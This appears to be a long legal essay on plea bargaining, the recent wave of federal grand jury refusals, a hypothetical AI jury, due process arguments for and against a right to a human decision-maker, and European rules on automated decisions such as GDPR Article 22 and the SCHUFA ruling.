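About 97 percent of the people sentenced in federal court in recent years had pleaded guilty. *Criminal Case Tracker Observations on Year One* (Salky 2026), a report for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, cites 1,656 federal criminal trials in the year to March 2025, including those before a judge alone. A plea must be voluntary, but prosecutors may threaten a heavier charge to get one. In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes*, the prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for passing a forged check for $88.30 if he pleaded guilty. Hayes refused, the prosecutor brought a repeat-offender charge, and Hayes received a life sentence, which the Supreme Court upheld.

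A federal defendant can also choose trial by a judge alone, if the prosecutor and the judge agree. Defendants have no right to a jury for a petty offense, which usually means one with a maximum sentence of six months or less. In civil cases a judge can end the case before trial by granting summary judgment when no reasonable jury could find for the other side, but a judge cannot convict a criminal defendant this way.

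Congress can do without a civil jury when a claim involves "public rights." The Supreme Court has never fully defined the term, but the Congressional Research Service lists taxes, immigration, public benefits and patents among the historic examples. Someone facing deportation or the loss of disability benefits gets no jury. Agencies in these fields handle large volumes of similar cases and have the most to gain from automation.

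States have more freedom than the federal government to charge serious crimes without a grand jury. A California prosecutor charged Joseph Hurtado with murder after a hearing before a magistrate, and a court sentenced him to death. In *Hurtado v. California* (1884), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require states to use grand juries. Most states now let prosecutors charge serious crimes in a similar way, as Ebony noted.

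### The grand jury's revival

Until 2025, the federal grand jury looked like a formality. Grand juries declined to indict six people in fiscal year 2016, the last year for which the government published figures, and an average of 15 a year between fiscal 2007 and 2016, according to the Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*. Prosecutors sought charges against 69,451 felony defendants in 2016, according to The Pulse of NH's *DOJ has faced uphill battle securing indictments against some administration opponents*, so grand juries declined to indict about one in 11,600. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a former federal judge could not recall a single refusal in almost 20 years on the bench.

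Grand jury procedure helps explain these figures. Grand jurors usually hear only the prosecution's side, apply a low standard of proof and need not be unanimous. In fiscal 2024 they indicted almost two people for every hour they were in session. Bruce Green, a former federal prosecutor who teaches law at Fordham University, told VOA that the grand jury was probably not a very effective protection against overreaching prosecutors.

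Refusals to indict began to accumulate in the summer of 2025, when the Trump administration sent federal agents into several cities. Grand jurors in Washington refused three times to indict Sidney Reid, whom prosecutors accused of assaulting an FBI agent during a protest. They also refused to indict Sean Dunn on a felony charge for throwing a sandwich at a border officer. Salky found 13 cases with at least one refusal in the year to January 20, 2026, nine of them in Washington, two in Chicago and two in eastern Virginia.

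In the Virginia cases, Judge Currie dismissed the first indictments of James Comey and Letitia James because Lindsey Halligan had no lawful appointment. The grand jury in Comey's case had rejected one of three proposed counts. Ten days after the dismissals, prosecutors asked a grand jury in Norfolk to indict James again, and it refused, according to ABC News' *Grand jury rejects DOJ's attempt to revive fraud case* (2025). A grand jury in Alexandria refused a week later, as Richer and Kunzelman (2025) reported in *Justice Department fails twice to re-indict New York Attorney General James*. None of the three grand juries that considered the charges against James gave reasons, so outsiders cannot tell why the first approved them and the other two refused.

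In February 2026 a Washington grand jury declined to indict six Democratic members of Congress over a video telling service members to refuse unlawful orders. Just Security's *Zero Evidence* counted at least 18 publicly reported refusals by the summer. In October another grand jury declined to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified to Congress about Trump's conduct on January 6, 2021, according to Richer and Tucker's *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump DOJ humiliated as grand jury rejects another indictment* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Washington grand jurors rejected a charge of voting twice in the 2024 election three days later.

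These numbers are hard to compare with the old ones. Salky notes that the government's statistics counted only refusals after which prosecutors dropped the case, whereas the recent tallies include cases they later revived. Many refusals also stay secret. News reports described several in Los Angeles in 2025, but Salky could not confirm one in any court record there. Grand juries indict roughly 50,000 people a year, so even if the true number of refusals is several times higher than 18, they still approve nearly every indictment prosecutors seek.

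Many of the refusals came in cases that mattered to the White House. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes them to politically motivated charges with inadequate evidence. It notes that Justice Department policy tells prosecutors to charge only if they would probably win at trial, so a case that fails the much lower test of probable cause is unusually weak. Defenders of the administration could answer that Washington voted overwhelmingly against Trump, and that some jurors may have been judging him rather than the evidence. Grand jury secrecy makes that impossible to rule out, but the refusals in Virginia are harder to explain that way.

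### What prosecutors can do after a refusal

Prosecutors may try another grand jury after one refuses to indict, since a refusal is not an acquittal. In one Washington gun case, a second grand jury indicted a man whom the first had declined to charge. Justice Department guidance requires the local US attorney to approve a second attempt, but this offers little protection when the US attorney wants the charges.

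Prosecutors can also charge a misdemeanor, which does not require a grand jury. They did so against Reid and Dunn, and trial juries acquitted both. Of the 13 jury trials for assaulting or interfering with immigration agents that Salky lists, ten ended in acquittal, compared with a normal federal acquittal rate of about 12 percent. The list is short and covers an unusual group of cases, but grand juries and trial juries seem to have reacted similarly.

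A prosecutor might also interfere with the grand jury itself. According to Particle.news, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed charges against four Democratic activists after finding that prosecutors had coached grand jurors outside the room and removed some who disagreed. Federal judges in Washington and Chicago now require notice of every refusal to indict, making refusals harder to hide. The national rule requires notice only when the person already faces a charge.

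Grand jurors were much harder to get around than the career prosecutors who resisted the Comey and James cases. Trump replaced Erik Siebert within days, but he could not pick the next grand jury. Software could make repeated attempts at an indictment easier by redrafting a case or rehearsing it on simulated jurors, but each attempt would still need 12 human votes to succeed.

### A defendant offered an AI jury

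Suppose a court offers a man charged with burglary a choice between twelve jurors and a panel of AI models. Suppose also that, in tests on old cases where DNA evidence later showed who was guilty, the panel convicted fewer innocent people and acquitted fewer guilty people than juries did.

The panel would find facts better than a jury. It might also be less influenced by the defendant's race or clothes, and it could explain its verdict. It might most benefit people who now plead guilty. An innocent man who faces five years if he pleads guilty and life if he loses at trial has good reason to want a quick, cheap and accurate hearing.

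A panel of AI models would serve the jury's other purposes less well. The government would presumably choose and update the models, so the panel would no longer be independent of the state. Twelve copies of one model would agree for reasons unrelated to the strength of the evidence, so their unanimity would mean little. Prosecutors with access to the panel could test each case before filing it and bring only those they were sure to win.

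The AI panel would also probably have convicted William Penn. Engineers could train it to acquit when a prosecution is unjust, but the government could retrain it. Human jurors can act on mercy, or bigotry, without anyone's permission. A defendant with a sound alibi might reasonably give up that independence for accuracy, but a protester who did throw the sandwich would be foolish to.

Under current law, a defendant could not insist on trial by a panel of AI jurors. The Supreme Court held in 1930 that a defendant may give up the right to a full jury of twelve, but in *Singer v. United States* (1965) it held that this creates no right to demand another kind of trial. The federal rules offer only a judge as the alternative. Even everyone's consent might not be enough. In 1985 Judge Richard Posner wrote for a federal appeals court that a conviction by "12 orangutans" would be invalid even if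 the defendant had agreed to them, because the community has its own interest in a civilized trial. That objection does not depend entirely on competence, so it could apply even to an AI panel with a proven record.

The parties might come close through a private bargain in which the prosecutor promises to drop the charges if the panel acquits. In 1975, the Michigan Supreme Court enforced a similar promise after a defendant had passed a lie-detector test. A defendant's promise to plead guilty if the panel convicts would be harder to enforce, because federal defendants may withdraw a plea for any reason until the judge accepts it.

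If legislators authorized the panel, prosecutors could offer shorter sentences to people who accepted it, as they now do for guilty pleas. Jurors might also think badly of a defendant who had turned down the more accurate tribunal, unless the judge kept them from learning of the offer.

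## Whether due process requires a human decision-maker

Most people who stand to lose a benefit, a license or a public job have no right to a jury. Their main constitutional protection is due process. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving any person "of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law," and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. The "person" in these clauses is whoever stands to lose something, and neither clause specifies who must make the decision.

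Due process covers decisions about particular people, not general rules. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver landowners had a right to be heard before the city charged each of them for paving a street. In 1915 it held that nobody had a right to a hearing on an across-the-board increase in the city's property valuations.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Citron uses an example from Colorado to explain how software blurs the line between deciding an individual case and making a general rule. Programmers there altered more than 900 rules while turning them into code for the state's benefits system. Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the streets. The system refuses to treat her as homeless, which reduces her food stamps. She cannot tell whether a worker misunderstood the facts or a programmer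 invented a rule against people who have stayed with relatives. A worker's mistake would entitle her to a hearing, while the public should have had a chance to comment on a new rule.

### Weighing the cost of mistakes

Courts use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process a person is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed the importance of what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedures would reduce it, and the government's interests, including cost. It held that a hearing after the benefits stopped was enough, partly because medical reports usually settle such cases.

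Judge Richard Posner has described the test as an attempt to minimize the combined cost of mistakes and the procedures that prevent them. Courts do not assign numbers to these costs, but hypothetical numbers can illustrate how the test could apply to software.

Suppose a state reviews 100,000 benefit recipients a year. Human examiners get 10 percent of the reviews wrong, and half of those errors, 5,000 a year, end the benefits of someone who still qualifies. Software gets 6 percent wrong, and if half of those errors also end benefits wrongly, 3,000 people are affected. Each wrongful termination costs the recipient $12,000 in lost income and hardship. A human review costs $400 and an automated one costs $10. Human review therefore causes $60 million in harm and costs $40 million to run, while the software causes $36 million in harm and costs $1 million to run. The *Mathews* balance favors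 the software by $63 million.

The state could still have a person check the software's decisions afterwards. Suppose the software ends benefits for 20,000 people, 3,000 of them wrongly. A reviewer who rereads every file, at $400 each, catches half of the errors but also reverses 5 percent of the correct decisions, and each of those reversals costs the state $12,000. A hearing costs $1,500 and brings out new evidence, so the officer corrects three quarters of the errors that people appeal but also reverses 5 percent of the correct decisions that they appeal. Software could hear an appeal for $50, but in this example it corrects only a quarter of its own errors.

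| Added step (all figures invented) | Wrongful endings corrected | Correct endings undone | Cost of the step | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person rereads all 20,000 files | 1,500 | 850 | $8.0 million | −$0.2 million |
| A person hears 4,000 appeals, half from people wrongly cut off | 1,500 | 100 | $6.0 million | $10.8 million |
| A person hears 4,000 appeals from a random mix of people | 450 | 170 | $6.0 million | −$2.6 million |
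| Software hears 4,000 appeals, half from people wrongly cut off | 500 | 100 | $0.2 million | $4.6 million |

A human hearing is the best option if people with good cases appeal more often than others. But if the software could correct just over half of the mistakes that people appealed, it would do as well as the officer at a fraction of the cost. On these figures, *Mathews* justifies an independent review, but the reviewer needs to be human only as long as humans do it better than software.

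Citron found a flaw in how courts apply the test to software. They tend to weigh one claimant's case at a time. Paying an expert $50,000 to examine the code looks absurd beside one claimant's loss of $12,000. But if the expert finds a programming mistake that wrongly ends benefits for 300 people each year, correcting it once would save claimants $3.6 million a year.

### Arguments for a human decision-maker

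The law professor Pasquale objects in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that courts using the *Mathews* test have often ignored the claimant's dignity. He argues that, in all but trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain oneself, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment and an appeal.

Pasquale's argument rests partly on what a hearing is. In *Morgan*, the stockyards case, the Supreme Court said that the one who decides must hear. Pasquale thinks people should be able to plead with someone who can understand at a visceral level what prison or the loss of an income means. He doesn't think it is enough for staff to gather information for "more authoritative machines."

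*Morgan* required the Secretary of Agriculture to consider the evidence, and a current language model can take testimony, ask follow-up questions and change its answer in response. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. It rejected written objections as a substitute partly because many recipients could not write effectively. A program that talks with them might meet that concern. Coglianese notes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review) that eBay customers who have used its automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Unlike those customers, welfare recipients cannot go elsewhere if they dislike how their dispute was handled.

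A related argument is that due process often requires a decision-maker to give reasons, and a reason must arguably belong to someone who accepts it and can answer for it. Software can produce a persuasive explanation that had nothing to do with how it reached its result. But people can also invent reasons afterwards, and courts seldom question officials about what they actually thought. An official could also easily satisfy a requirement that reasons belong to a person by signing the software's explanation.

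Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment. This argument would hold even if software judged better than people. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft could one day be tried for theft under the same law, but a program cannot go to prison. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

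Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. If the purpose is to make judges take a case seriously, for example, carefully testing an AI judge might do more than a human judge's fear of prison. Existing law also falls short of the ideal, since an immigration judge who is a US citizen can order a deportation without any risk of being deported. The role-reversal argument works best for ordinary crimes and for benefits that anyone might need, such as disability payments.

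*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role reversal also makes mercy possible, and that mercy could not be automated even in principle. Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture, which UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. Justice gives people what they deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and no rule can fully explain it. Engineers could train a model to be lenient with, say, parents of young children, but that leniency would then be another rule.

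The law professor Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the hope of mercy cannot support a right to a human decision-maker, because nobody is entitled to mercy. This argument is incomplete, because a person can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, but in 1998 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts might intervene if a state decided clemency requests by flipping a coin.

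The argument that a human decision-maker can show mercy fits sentencing, parole and pardons much better than benefit reviews, because many officials have no power to be merciful. A disability examiner, for example, may not continue benefits out of kindness for someone who has plainly recovered. Discretion can also put one person at another's mercy. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that removing it makes people freer and more equal, because they no longer depend on the will of an official. But they would still depend on whoever configures the software, and that person would have power over everyone at once.

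### Huq's case against a general right

Huq notes that every automated decision has some human element, because people choose the system's goal, select its training data and correct its mistakes. He concludes that a right to a human decision is meaningful only if it requires a person to take part after the software has assessed the particular case. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, comes close to this. Huq examines four possible justifications and finds that none supports a general right to a human decision.

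Concerns about accuracy do not establish a right to a human decision-maker, because due process has never guaranteed a correct result in every case. It requires only that the system as a whole keep mistakes to an acceptable level, and Huq thinks machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks both can do. One study he cites predicted that software could cut the rate of repeat offending among domestic violence defendants released before trial from 20 to 10 percent.

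A more sympathetic argument for requiring a human decision-maker rests on the interests of the person affected. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and she got help only when a conscientious employee looked into the result. Huq replies that an adviser designing a system has to count the mistakes reviewers add as well as those they correct. Reviewers cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones, and wealthier or better-informed people may be more likely to appeal whether or not they have a good case.

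He supports this with the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that bound judges until the Supreme Court made it advisory in 2005. Differences between judges' sentences then increased, doubling by one estimate, and some research found that racial gaps widened too. But more variation does not necessarily mean more mistakes, because the guidelines were never a measure of the correct sentence.

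Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to describe personal failures to a stranger who takes a dislike to them, and might find a program that does not judge people easier to deal with.

Another possible justification is that the state owes people reasons when it acts against them. But officials already make many decisions without giving reasons, such as a judge's ruling on an objection at trial. Designers also build their reasons into the software in advance, where nobody can quietly change them to suit one case. Still, a person who has lost a benefit wants to know why those general reasons applied to them.

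The state might also owe each person treatment as an individual rather than as a member of a statistical group. Huq answers that software can consider individual evidence too, and that predictions always rely on comparisons. He takes the objection more seriously when the state blames someone for a past act. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time. Its owner, who is away, can guess that the screen is blue now, but a friend who walks past can see it. Only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual color. A fine based on statistical evidence like the owner's would not deter anyone, because it would be just as likely whether or not the person had done anything wrong. This is a good reason to keep statistical profiles out of findings of guilt, but not to exclude software that examines the evidence in the case.

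The last justification concerns effects on society. Requiring a human decision-maker makes state power harder to use, and Huq accepts that this might be desirable for lethal drones. Automated decisions may also strengthen the governments and large companies that hold the data. But he thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct that imbalance by demanding human review one case at a time. The right would also mainly protect those who know how to use it.

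This answer works against a right that each claimant has to invoke, but it has little bearing on a rule requiring an official to approve every termination of benefits, which would apply even if nobody complained. Such a rule would preserve officials who could refuse, although the first row of the table suggests that the state might pay for it without reducing the total cost of mistakes.

Huq still limited what machines should do, because in 2020 he saw no prospect that they could make decisions with a moral element. Language models now discuss moral questions fluently, so that limit reserves less work for people than it did. Readers who accept the rest of his argument would have to decide whether they object to machines making such decisions because machines lack competence or for some other reason.

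### Better decisions or human ones

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The software would have to use sound data, meet professional standards, and take account of privacy and equality. Coglianese supports this approach and thinks people may eventually demand automated decisions as a right. Some claimants now wait years for a perfunctory hearing. Human decisions can also be inconsistent. Research published in 2011 found that approval rates among the 15 busiest judges in one Social Security hearing office ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 90 percent, so at least some of those judges must have been making many mistakes.

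This position depends on somebody finding flaws in the software. Coglianese wants agencies to test and audit the software repeatedly, but an agency that is saving money has little reason to look hard. People who appeal have a strong reason to look for flaws, and the agency spends nothing on their complaints until it has to answer them. Huq accepts that individual reviews could help detect wider problems.

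Citron gives more attention to making those complaints effective. She would require systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Colorado's system had none, and one family there received 71 conflicting notices about its health coverage in six months. She would also train hearing officers to doubt computers and make them explain in detail why they relied on one. She favors automation where consistency matters most, and human discretion where a policy lets people plead special circumstances.

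Pasquale worries that governments will pay people to give up due process protections. He imagines a state that offers disability recipients an extra $20 a month if they let it search their social media accounts and agree that a machine-learning program may end their benefits without appeal. A person who needs the money will probably sign. The Supreme Court held in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) that a state that creates a property right cannot authorize taking it away without due process. Pasquale fears that side agreements would let states do this anyway, and thinks courts should refuse to enforce them.

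His objection applies whether or not the program is accurate. Accuracy matters a great deal to Coglianese and Huq, and a claimant who understood the error rates might reasonably prefer the program. But few claimants would know those rates, and the state that wrote the contract would also run the program.

### What courts have required

The Wisconsin Supreme Court came closest to requiring a human decision-maker in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. The judge had seen a report that rated him a high risk, produced by COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula was secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy prevented him from challenging the formula. The court upheld the sentence, noting that he could check the information about him and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also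 held that due process does not allow a risk score to be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely stay in the community.

Huq concludes that the ruling requires a human judge. But the requirement is easy to meet, because a judge who always follows the score can usually list other reasons for the sentence. The court also required written warnings about the program's limits, which inform judges but don't require them to do anything differently.

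In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let teachers' due process claim go to trial even though human officials had made the formal decisions about their contracts. The district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had improved students' test scores, and in 2011 it declined to renew more than 200 contracts over low ratings. The company that made the software treated its method as a trade secret, so not even the district could check a rating. The judge allowed the claim because the teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not check.

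A 2016 ruling in Idaho had a similar result. The state used a formula to set budgets for the care of disabled adults, and a federal judge held that it was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He ordered the state to improve the formula and test it regularly, but did not require the state to replace it with people. This remedy is close to what Huq recommends.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS accuse claimants of fraud without any review by staff. The system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated silence as an admission. The state then took their tax refunds and wages. Pasquale reports that MiDAS charged more than 40,000 people about five times their original benefits, and that 93 percent of the charges were wrong.

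The 93 percent figure comes from the state's first review, of about 22,000 cases. In a later, larger count, 85 percent of the accusations made by software alone were wrong, and even when staff took some part, 44 percent were wrong. MiDAS fails the *Mathews* test on accuracy alone, so a court could rule against it without preferring human decision-makers.

In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants sue officials at Michigan's unemployment agency for due process violations, mainly because people had received poor notice and no real chance to respond before the state took their money. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Neither ruling established a right to a human decision-maker.

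### A human by inference

Under these cases, the government must tell people what it intends to do and why, give them a real chance to contest it, and provide an impartial decision-maker. A requirement that the decision-maker be human is at most an inference. In 2021, Pasquale knew of no top court that had settled the question. He infers this requirement from the fact that the cases all involved humans facing other humans. But courts had no other kind of decision-maker in mind, so their silence is weak evidence that they would reject one.

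The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies to rely on formulas. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), it approved a table that Social Security judges use to decide whether someone can still work. The judge determines the person's age, education, work experience and physical capacity, and the table often determines the result. The judge still finds the facts and hears objections, so the case does not show that an agency could automate the whole hearing.

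The rule on impartiality is more likely to cause trouble for an automated system. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received part of the fines. In 1982, the Court let private insurers choose the officers who heard Medicare disputes, because the government paid the claims and neither the insurers nor the officers gained by refusing them. The vendor of an automated system may earn a share of the savings, as the companies in Medicare's WISeR model do. A claimant could argue that such a vendor has a financial interest in the outcome, as the mayor did.

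An agency automating its reviews would be safest if it let software make the initial decisions and kept human hearing officers for people who object. In the invented example, officers would hear 4,000 appeals, and no official would have a chance to refuse any of the other 16,000 terminations.

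## Article 22 of the GDPR and European rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, explicitly gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. American courts have not found such a right in due process. The rule binds both companies and public bodies, but it has a broad exception for decisions that a statute authorizes, so national law largely determines which government decisions still need an official.

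Article 22 grew out of a rule in the French data protection law of 1978, which also keeps personality profiles out of court rulings. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of the rule to every member state. It covered only decisions that evaluated someone's personal characteristics, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work, and each country had to write it into its own law. People rarely invoked it. The GDPR applies directly throughout the EU, and on most readings Article 22 covers any decision that software makes about a person, even one that only applies a fixed formula.

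### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 protects individuals, so a company that loses a subsidy cannot rely on it. Government decisions often have the legal or similarly significant effects that the article requires. In 2018 the EU's national data protection authorities issued guidelines that give refusing someone a housing benefit, citizenship or entry at a border as examples of legal effects. A "similarly significant" effect has serious consequences for a person even if it leaves their legal rights unchanged, as when a lender rejects an online loan application.

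Most disputes concern the word "solely." Under the guidelines, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without influencing it does not count. If one click by an employee were enough, the rule would be as easy to satisfy as Virginia's requirement of human "involvement" in criminal cases.

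The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, after drivers sued Uber for cutting them off over alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, and the company said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. The GDPR requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This puts a European agency in a weaker position than an American one, because an American court would presume that the official had reviewed the file properly and would rarely let a challenger inquire into the review.

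### The exception for governments

Article 22 allows a decision to be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

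Public agencies seldom have contracts with the people they make decisions about. Under the GDPR, consent given to a public authority is also suspect, because people can hardly refuse. Agencies therefore rely on authorization by law. The authorizing law must contain "suitable measures" to protect the person, but Article 22 does not list any for this exception. Its wording alone could allow a parliament to let software end benefits without guaranteeing human review. The EU's Court of Justice has since interpreted the requirement more strictly, and its SCHUFA judgment states that suitable measures include at least the right to human intervention.

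Even on that reading, a human reviews the decision only after it is made and only if the affected person asks, so the payment can stop before any official has agreed to it. Article 22 gives a human a veto only where no law has authorized automation, because the agency then needs a person to make the actual decision. National law can also restrict the right for purposes such as public security and taxation, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

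People can enforce Article 22 more easily than most of the American rules. Anyone affected can complain free of charge to an independent data protection authority, which can order an agency to stop using a system. However, the GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies. A decision that breaches Article 22 is also not automatically void under the GDPR, and national administrative law determines what happens to it.

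### Scores that decide

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, the applicant asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached its score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

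In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that the automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The referring German court had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision could leave a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the credit agency that calculated it would have no duty to explain it. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

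The ruling affects officials who rely on scores from elsewhere. Suppose a finance ministry rates every benefit recipient for the risk of fraud and sends the ratings to local offices. If caseworkers stop payments to nearly everyone above a cutoff, the ministry is probably making automated decisions when it calculates the ratings, even though the caseworkers sign the final decisions. The ministry would then need a law that authorizes automated decisions. If the caseworkers examine the files and often reach a different conclusion, the ratings are only decision support.

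A low override rate helps a challenger much more in Europe than in the United States after *Consumers' Research*. Under the SCHUFA ruling, near-total agreement with a score is evidence that the score was the decision, though the Court did not explain how to tell rubber-stamping from justified agreement with accurate software. The ruling also makes the producer of a score responsible for how other people use it, even though the producer may not know how they use it.

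Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public agency two weeks later. The national employment service had built a program that used data such as age, sex, education and past employment to estimate each jobseeker's chances of finding work. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which affected the help they would receive, although advisers could change the result. The court held that the calculation could itself be an automated decision if advisers drew strongly on it, and sent the case back to a lower court.

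### The explanation a person can demand

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk, and the customer spent years trying to find out why.

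The Court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, in a form that an ordinary person could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law may not automatically exempt trade secrets from disclosure.

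An agency that uses a language model could easily test how changing one fact affects the result, but it would find it much harder to state the principles the model actually applied.

The duty to explain applies mainly to decisions covered by Article 22. An agency that adds genuine human review may therefore have to tell people less about its software than one that fully automates its decisions.

### Police and passenger data

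A separate 2016 directive covers personal data that police and prosecutors use in criminal matters. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect the person, unless a law authorizes them and provides at least for human intervention. It has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

Stricter rules apply to the screening of airline passengers. Airlines must send passenger records to national police units, which search them for possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must check each match before anyone acts on it. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice held that police may not screen passengers with self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 these checks had cleared at least five out of six people the software had flagged,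 which suggests that reviewers in this setting were not simply approving its matches.

### Germany, France and Finland

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. Decisions that involve either are reserved for people, regardless of how good the software is. Discretion means that officials may choose what to do once they have established the facts, such as whether to order the owner of an illegally built garage to tear it down. A margin of judgment means that courts will largely accept the authority's view on whether a case meets a vague standard, as they do with exam grades.

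Section 35a does not stop an official from accepting a draft written by software, because the decision is then not fully automated. The notice may not show who made the decision, since German law has allowed computer-produced notices to be sent unsigned since the 1970s.

Looser rules apply to the German offices that issue the most decisions. A tax office may issue an assessment by software alone unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated text field on the return. Tax offices that use software to pick out risky returns must also send a random sample to officials for a full check. The rule on social benefits also allows full automation unless a case needs an official's attention, and it does not exclude discretionary decisions.

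France lets agencies automate a wider range of decisions but requires them to explain how they did it. Parliament opened individual administrative decisions to full automation in 2018, and senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation. The Council upheld the law in June 2018 because of its safeguards. The notice of a decision must state that an algorithm made it, and since July 2020 a fully automated decision without that statement has been void. The software may not use sensitive data. An agency may not rely on the algorithm alone to answer a person's appeal to it.

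The Council added the condition that an agency must control the software and its changes well enough to explain to people, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it processed their case. Agencies therefore may not use algorithms that can revise their own rules without human control and approval as the sole basis of a decision. An agency could still use machine learning if it trained, tested and approved a model, then left it unchanged until the next approval. For current models, the duty to explain each case in detail may be a greater obstacle than the limit on self-revision.

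Finland's rule on automated decisions grew out of the personal liability of officials. Under section 118 of its constitution, civil servants are responsible for the lawfulness of what they do, and anyone whose rights they violate may ask that they be punished and may claim damages. In 2019 the parliamentary committee that reviews whether bills comply with the constitution asked who would be liable when the immigration service's software made a decision, and called for general legislation. The same year a deputy parliamentary ombudsman criticized the tax administration for issuing automated decisions without a proper legal basis.

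Finland's law on automated decisions took effect in May 2023. Authorities may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow rules that people drew up in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes a model that learns its rules from data. The person affected must usually be able to request a free review, which software may not decide. The authority must formally approve the system before using it and document who is responsible for it.

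Finnish law makes somebody answerable for an automated decision, but that person may never have seen the case. An official could refuse to approve an unlawful set of rules, which might protect more people than refusing one case at a time. Once the rules are in place, though, no official has to agree to each result. Sweden attached no comparable conditions. Its 2017 Administrative Procedure Act simply lists automation among the ways an authority may make a decision.

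### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's data rules. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft that member governments used in their negotiations. The proposal would replace the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under one of the three exceptions. It would also widen the contract exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it.

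In *Beyond Simplification*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in hiring, lending and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

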